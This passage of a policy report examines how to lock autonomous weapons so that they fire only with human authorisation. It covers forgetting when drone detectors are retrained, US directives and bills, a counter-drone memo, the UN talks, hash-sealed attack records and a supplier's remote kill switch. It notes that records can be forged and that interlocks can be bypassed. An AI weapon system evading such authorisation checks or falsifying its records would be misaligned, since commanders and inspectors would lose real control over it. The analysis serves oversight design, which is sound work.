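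Little evidence exists yet on how such a scheme performs. *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026), a technical report whose code is on Oktenli's website, describes a related recovery design. That design had been tested only in simulation, in 350 runs covering seven kinds of fault, and the physical rover was still being built.

### What new training does to old abilities

When developers train a neural network on new data, it can lose abilities it learned from the old data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Nguyen and colleagues measured it by training one drone detector on three sets of thermal images in turn. Most drones in the first set were medium-sized, those in the second varied widely in size, and nearly all those in the third were tiny or small.

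After each stage they tested the detector on images from the first set. The scores run from 0 to 1 and reward finding drones and locating them correctly without false alarms:

| Size of drone in the image | After the first set | After the second set | After the third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Small | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.060 |
| Normal | 0.719 | 0.684 | 0.079 |
| Large | 0.461 | 0.494 | 0.000 |
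| All | 0.673 | 0.640 | 0.068 |

For the second set, the researchers kept a frozen copy of the earlier model as a "teacher" and penalised the new model when its outputs differed from the copy's. The detector kept 95 per cent of its original score. For the third set they used plain retraining, and it lost 90 per cent. Its ability to find large drones almost disappeared during the first pass through the new images, and it scored only 0.083 on the third set.

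The trained parameters had barely changed. On a measure where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction as before, they scored 0.987 after the third set and 0.935 after the second, so the detector forgot far more in the stage when its parameters moved less. The researchers suggest that it lost its ability to find large drones because the third set contained none and strong training signals from small drones dominated. They call this a candidate explanation because they did not isolate the cause.

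A reviewer therefore can't judge an update to a weapon's model by how much the numbers in it have changed. Retraining on whatever the weapon has seen lately may also be dangerous. A classifier retrained on a month of pictures without farm machinery might become worse at recognising a harvester. The drone study did not test this directly. Its detector had only one category, so forgetting made it miss drones, whereas forgetting might make a classifier with several categories give wrong labels.

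Mixing 300 stored images from the old training into the new, 75 for each size of drone, raised the score on the first set from 0.068 to 0.362. Choosing the 75 at random gave 0.451, better than a more elaborate selection method. Both scores are still well below the original 0.673.

The researchers ran the third stage only once for each method and changed some training settings between stages. They also didn't test the second stage without a teacher, so they can't say how much the teacher helped. Large drones were a fragile case because the detector's design suited small ones. The collapse is too big to dismiss as noise, but its exact size and cause remain uncertain.

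Other work shows that forgetting depends heavily on the method. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) compares programs that detect defects in industrial products. One program, whose main network was kept frozen, forgot nothing on two standard image sets. Another became slightly better at earlier tasks when it trained on images with gradual changes in colour or blur. Such gradual changes caused less forgetting than separate new tasks did.

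Learning on a small onboard computer is harder. *Latent Replay Detection* (2026) describes a training method for detectors on microcontrollers with 64 kilobytes of memory. In one test, plain retraining caused 85.3 per cent forgetting and the new method caused 66.7 per cent. In another test, the new method caused none. A weapon can carry a much more powerful computer, but the method's results vary so much between tests that a developer would have to measure forgetting on the weapon's own tasks.

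Continuous learning would also be hard to combine with the evidence lock, because every adjustment creates a new version of the model, which would cancel every outstanding authorisation. A designer could avoid this by letting a copy of the model learn in the background while the approved version continues to assign the labels. People could then test the copy after the mission and decide whether to use it.

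### Who approves the next version?

The simplest way to control updates is to freeze the model, so that an approval given at 10:00 refers to the same model at 10:01. But a frozen model keeps its weaknesses, so the radar network that did badly in new scenes would keep failing there until someone retrained it. An enemy can also change its camouflage much faster than an army replaces its weapons. Freezing makes most sense for the length of a mission, when nobody can test a new version.

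Between missions, developers can retest each new version and sign it digitally, and the weapon can be set to load only versions with a valid signature. The signature proves that the file is the one the testers approved, but they may have tested it poorly.

Retesting should cover old abilities as well as new ones, and an overall score can hide a serious loss. Large drones made up 3.7 per cent of the training and validation images in the first dataset that Nguyen and colleagues used. A detector that missed every large drone but found all the others would still find 96 per cent on a test with that mix. Testers therefore need a separate minimum score for each kind of target and for each common harmless object, such as a bus. They also need tens of thousands of scenes to show that wrong labels are rare. If developers see the results for the same scenes every time, they will gradually fit the model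 to the test.

The Department of Defense requires testing of any changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests. A modified autonomous weapon also needs new senior approval if its algorithms or intended targets differ substantially enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The drone study shows why "substantially" has to be judged by changes in the model's behaviour, not by how far its parameters moved.

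A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires people to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical software functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. MeriTalk describes the rule as covering code that AI tools write or modify, which is different from retraining a targeting model on new pictures.

#### Approving limits in advance

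The US medical-device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has a way to avoid a full review of every update. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the original device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan have three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
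- a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, including how it will manage data and retrain the model
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

The regulator reviews the plan once, and the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August 2025 edition of the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application. The guidance is not binding. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes an FDA draft under which a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated."

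A similar plan for a weapon could allow developers to retrain the classifier on pictures of the same vehicles in snow. It could set a minimum score for each type of vehicle, require that the new version mislabel no more buses than the old one, and rule out new target categories. Routine updates would then reach the weapon sooner, but widening the list of targets would require a new review.

Target classifications can be harder to check than medical diagnoses. A hospital often finds out later whether a patient had the disease, so the manufacturer can check the software's answer. After an attack, it may be impossible to inspect the wreckage, and the weapon's record may contain only the label that led to the shot. If developers retrain the model on those labels as though they were correct, they train it to repeat its mistakes.

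Enemies can also use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what an adaptive system observes and create weaknesses in how it adapts, Homeland Security Newswire warns. A plan for a weapon would therefore need a rule that few medical plans need, requiring people to confirm what the objects in battlefield pictures were, using a source other than the weapon's own labels, before developers train the system on them.

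## What do the rules require, and can outsiders check?

No American rule now in force requires a fire-authorisation interlock by name. The closest is Directive 3000.09, the 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons. It sets goals that an interlock would help to meet but lets each programme decide how to meet them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense requires hardware and software with safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity suited to the harm that an unintended engagement, or interference by someone without authority, could cause. Anti-tamper mechanisms make it hard to alter a weapon or study how it works, for example by erasing a secret key when someone opens the case. The displays must also show trained operators the weapon's state, which actions they have to perform and which the weapon will perform itself. Such a display might have shown the Patriot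 crew in 2003 that ordering the launchers to "ready" would let the software fire.

The directive requires a weapon to complete each engagement within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. These limits resemble the expiry time and the area set in an authorisation token. However, the directive lists training, doctrine and tactics alongside testing as measures that should give confidence in the limits, so a programme can rely partly on orders to the crew.

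The rule is stricter for autonomous weapons that need senior approval. Before formal development, three senior officials must verify that the design itself keeps each engagement within the limits or stops it. A second review follows before the weapon enters service. Many weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

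After a weapon's first operational tests, its developers must test every further change to check that critical safety features still work as well as before. Testers must also look for new operating states, such as an added search mode. If a change affects how the weapon moves between states, they may have to test the whole weapon again.

Retraining a classifier may change which objects a launcher identifies as tanks without adding any operating states, because the launcher still searches, tracks, waits and fires in the same order. The general duty to test changes covers retraining, but a test plan organised around operating states could miss its effects. The department also wants developers to be able to reprogram these systems quickly to correct unwanted behaviour. That would help if a classifier began mislabelling buses, but it also makes frequent changes easier.

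The directive does not require a weapon to authenticate an order, or require a separate component to check for permission before the weapon fires. A programme could meet the directive's goals with a key, a token or strict orders, provided it convinced the testers and reviewers.

### The overdue update

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, ordered an update by 3 September. As of late November, the update does not appear to be public, so nobody outside the government can say what it will change.

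According to Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum says the new directive must account for AI's rapidly changing capabilities, and the department must adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities." An authorisation lock would serve the second requirement, because it makes firing depend on someone with the power to permit it. Better training or a clearer order could also satisfy the wording.

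*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revision to targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the doctrine, humans initiate actions in current systems, but in future systems AI is expected to initiate them while humans monitor. The doctrine adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

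The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. The change would still matter for interlocks, because a lock cannot require approval of each target if the person only monitors.

### The Senate bill and the HALO Act

The Pentagon cannot rewrite a law the way it can rewrite its own directive. In June 2026 senators put forward several bills on autonomous weapons, and the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. Two days before the committee finished, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a stricter alternative, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act.

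According to Arms Control Today, the committee's text would make the existing senior review a legal requirement. Systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop, fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

The fail-safe requirement comes closest to an interlock, but manual control works only while the operator is in contact with the weapon. Under the HALO Act, if communications failed or became unreliable, an uncrewed weapon would have to be unable to select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The weapon also could not widen its own limits on actions, targets, area or time without explicit human authorisation.

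| | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's bill | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels" of human judgment | The same, with ultimate human responsibility | A designated commander has ultimate control |
| Weapon widens its own limits | No separate rule | None reported | Forbidden without explicit human authorisation |
| Communications fail | No separate rule | None reported, apart from fail-safe mechanisms | No attacks on targets not already selected |
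| Semi-autonomous weapon skips senior review | If nobody intends it to act autonomously | Keeps the existing review process | Only if it is unable to act autonomously |
| Modified weapon needs new review | If it differs "substantially" | Keeps the existing review process | If it differs "materially" |
| Status in late November 2026 | In force, update overdue | House and Senate still negotiating | Introduced, not passed |

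The rule on lost communications in Schiff's bill resembles one in the first edition of Directive 3000.09, from 2012, which covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. The 2023 edition left that rule out. The bill would bring it back and extend it to autonomous weapons.

The difference over senior review matters even more for interlocks. Under the directive, a weapon that can choose its own targets may skip the review if the department means to use it only in a semi-autonomous way. The HALO Act would require review of any weapon with that ability, regardless of intended use. A developer who wanted to avoid review would have to remove the ability or lock it out, and so would have a reason to build an interlock.

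The HALO Act would not stop every shot at a mislabelled object. Its rule on lost communications mentions classes of target as well as individual targets, so it appears to let an operator select "tanks" in advance. A drone that then lost its link could attack anything its software labelled a tank, including a bus. The Act's ban on widening the drone's limits would not prevent this, because the limits would still be "tanks".

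Some of the bill's exceptions are also wide. Its main design rules would not apply to a system whose only purpose is to identify possible targets, even though an operator may depend completely on such a system, as with the combine harvester labelled as a tank. Another exception covers defences that must fire too quickly for a human to approve each shot, as long as nobody is likely to be killed or badly hurt. It lists systems that defend against incoming munitions, and then "unmanned aircraft systems". The drafters probably meant defences against drones, but the words could also cover drones themselves.

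The definition of the responsible commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system could cause practical trouble. Read literally, it could require a general far from the battlefield to review any use of force against a previously unauthorised target. A short delay might be acceptable for a planned strike on a depot, but not for a unit under attack.

The HALO Act has stronger enforcement than the directive. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law, and the department would then have another 180 days to review the systems it already uses. If the secretary of defense could not attest that a system met the requirements, the department would have to stop using it immediately. The bill also lacks the directive's waiver for urgent military need.

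The committee's text mostly follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to Arms Control Today. The House committee's version mainly tells the Pentagon to update the directive and leaves more of the detail to it. Work on a negotiated version was still under way in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

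That version may not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, when all unfinished bills lapse. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill's future as uncertain, partly because of disputes over spending and Iran. But Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as in line to chair the Senate committee. As chair, he would be well placed to revive his text if it fails this year.

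### Is a retrained classifier a material change?

On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the use of weapons against drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the announcement. Under the memorandum, the armed services may not repeat a safety review that a weapon has already passed for the same configuration and use, unless a "material change" has created a new risk.

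Suppose a gun defends an air base against small drones, and its developers retrain the classifier on a month of new pictures. The gun, ammunition and mission stay the same. Whether the services may review the weapon again depends first on what "configuration" means. Engineers normally count the software version as part of a system's configuration. On that reading, retraining the classifier creates a new configuration, so the ban on repeat reviews does not apply.

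ExecutiveGov's summary omits "configuration" and refers only to the same system and use case. Anyone who applies the rule that way will probably treat the retrained gun as the same weapon. The gun would then need a new review only if a material change created a new risk, and the announcement does not define "material".

This test is difficult to apply to learned software, because only testing the retrained model can show whether retraining has created a new risk. The drone-detection study by Nguyen and colleagues showed that the size of the update doesn't indicate whether it has. The safer reading is that any change to the classifier's parameters is material until tests on each kind of target, and on harmless objects such as light aircraft, show otherwise.

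The memo's other provisions encourage officials to read "material" narrowly. Approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk, and ExecutiveGov reports that any refusal needs a signed explanation. An official who approves a retrained model too quickly does not have to explain that decision at the time. The department has good reasons to hurry, since drones have repeatedly flown over American bases and late defences leave them exposed for longer. It also stresses that its policy does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or of service members.

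The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 still apply under the memo. A supervised gun that defends a base may be exempt from senior review, but its developers must still test changes. The memo affects whether a separate safety review examines those changes. That review matters because developers may not think to test for harms outside their own requirements.

Sharing results between bases could improve safety as well as speed. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth describes the counter-drone task force as a store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safeguards. If one base finds that a classifier mistakes gliders for drones, other bases using the same model could learn about it before they fire at a glider.

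Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. The corrections reported in Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, concern which lawyers handle legal reviews but do not settle what counts as a material change.

### What the UN talks have produced

Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. They reportedly agreed on a text in September 2026. The treaty's review conference reportedly decided in November to extend the talks by two years.

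The group had already agreed in its 2023 report that, when necessary, countries should limit the types of target a weapon can engage, and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Later drafts suggested that countries could do this partly through mechanisms that make a weapon destroy or deactivate itself. A munition that shuts down after 30 minutes has a technical lock on time, but the lock doesn't check whether anyone authorised the target.

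If the September text kept this approach, it treats locks as one way to limit a weapon and does not require an authorisation interlock. Neither the text nor the decision to continue talks is a treaty, so neither can oblige a country to fit an interlock.

The group decides by consensus, which lets a single country block a stricter rule. This slows progress, but it also keeps the countries most likely to build these weapons involved in the talks. A treaty among countries that don't plan to build them could be much stricter yet have less effect. Even a strict treaty would achieve little if countries could secretly break it, and checking software is much harder than counting missiles.

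### Could records prove that a person decided?

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on these weapons. The paper proposes a way to check whether people were making the decisions to fire. Each country would keep tamper-proof records of its attacks and give an outside body enough information to detect later changes, without handing over the records.

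A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. When an operator approves a shot, the control system saves the picture on the screen, the operator's command, the time and the weapon's identity.
2. The system calculates a hash of the record, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel.
3. The country sends the hash to the outside body, which notes when it arrived.
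4. If someone later questions the attack, the country shows inspectors the full record, and they calculate the hash again.

If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the record since the country sent the first one. A government could not invent an operator's approval after a strike had caused a scandal, because the forged record would not match any earlier hash. The records could also help a government prove that it was telling the truth, for example by showing which officer had consented to the launch in a case like the *Saratoga*'s.

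The match would not prove that the record was true when the system made it. A dishonest government could program its weapons to record an approval that nobody gave. Video of the operator would make an approval harder to fake, but a real person could still approve every label without looking at the picture. The records would then prove only that someone pressed a button, not that they made a judgement.

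#### Missing records

An unauthorised attack may also leave no record. Weapons could number their records and include each record's hash in the next one, so that a deleted record would leave a gap. But this would not reveal a shot that the weapon never recorded, so inspectors would need other evidence, such as a crater or a count of missiles, to know that a record was missing.

For attacks that have records, inspectors could check a sample. If one record in 100 showed no human decision, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the proportion were one in 1,000, inspectors would need about 3,000 records for the same chance. This works only if the country cannot choose or forge the records that inspectors see.

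#### Secrecy

A country could deposit a hash during a war without revealing the picture or the target. The number and timing of the hashes might still reveal how often its forces were attacking. The country could hide the pattern by sending hashes in daily batches, but it would then have up to a day to alter a record before the outside body received the hash.

The main difficulty is that a full record may show inspectors how well a sensor works, where a unit was hiding or how the army identified a commander. Countries could agree to wait several years before sharing it, or to show it only to a few trusted inspectors. A government could still refuse, and outsiders would not know whether it was protecting a military secret or hiding a violation.

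#### Software that changes after an inspection

An inspector who examines a weapon cannot know what software it will run later. A software change may allow a drone that used to wait for an operator to choose its own targets. Including a hash of the software in each attack record would help, but only if the weapon itself accurately reported which version it was running.

A protected chip could measure the software and sign the result, much as some computers check their own software when they start. Both the inspectors and the army would have to trust the chip, but the inspectors would worry that the army had altered it, and the army would worry that a foreign-made part could be used to spy on the weapon or disable it. Hardware locks would be easier to inspect. If the firing circuit cannot close without an operator's switch, a software update could not enable autonomous firing unless the army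 also rebuilt the circuit.

#### Wreckage

Without records, investigators often have to rely on whatever survives an explosion. A missing antenna and some stored code, like those found in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage, can suggest that a drone chose its own target but can't prove it. Investigators might have recovered no code from a better-protected computer.

Inspecting a drone, even an undamaged one, reveals mainly what it was able to do. A drone that can choose targets may have attacked one that a person picked before launch. The American definition of "semi-autonomous" depends on how a military intends to use the weapon, so inspecting the hardware cannot always settle whether a weapon meets it. A definition based on ability, like the one in the HALO Act's exemption, would be easier to check.

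The American bills would create records for internal use. The HALO Act would require these records to cover target data, the system's decision logic and the operator's actions in enough detail for a later review. The Senate committee's bill would also create a store of reports on failures and near misses, according to Arms Control Today. If the armed forces counted blocked commands as near misses, these reports could supply some of the missing evidence on how often locks work.

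Neither measure would give foreign governments or the public a way to check for themselves. Congress would have better access, but it would depend on the Pentagon for the facts. The Senate bill would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that these systems work as expected, but the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

### Should a supplier be able to hold the lock?

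A company that makes software for weapons might also want to restrict its use. The Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, publicly disputed such restrictions in 2026. In January Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, Arms Control Today reports. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States.

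President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic sued. The supply chain label is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A supplier has some basis for this judgement, because it has tested its model more than anyone else and may know of faults that a customer has not found. It also has a moral reason to refuse if it believes a use will kill people by mistake.

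The Pentagon holds that the company must allow any use the department considers lawful. Supporters can argue that elected leaders and the officers under them, rather than an unelected software company, are responsible for decisions about force. A commander also needs to know before a battle that a weapon will work. If a supplier could withdraw its model because it disagreed with an operation, soldiers depending on that model might die.

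The strength of these arguments depends on the kind of control the supplier has. A contract that forbids autonomous firing is a rule, which the supplier can enforce only by going to court or ending the service. Training a model to refuse certain requests builds the restriction into the software, but a learned refusal may fail unpredictably. A remote switch that disables the model is a true interlock, and the supplier controls it.

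That switch would also create a serious risk of common-cause failure. One mistaken signal could disable every weapon that used the model, and an enemy who broke into the company's network might do the same deliberately. NSPM-11 reportedly bars suppliers from being able to disable AI that the military uses. The case for this ban is strongest for defensive weapons, where a sudden refusal to fire could get a crew killed.

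Under the bar, a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault could warn the military but could not shut down the faulty version itself. The military could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand who receives such warnings and how quickly that person must act on them. The supplier would provide the evidence, and an officer would decide whether to stop using the weapon.

Permissive action links on nuclear weapons are a precedent for giving the unlocking codes to someone other than the people who have the weapon. But the higher authorities who hold those codes also have the power to permit the weapon's use, which a software supplier does not.

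Keeping the key within the military makes the chain of command clear, but the lock then restrains operators and junior commanders much more than it restrains the military as a whole. If senior leaders decide to remove the lock, no supplier can stop them. The remaining outside limits would come from courts and from laws such as those now proposed in Congress.
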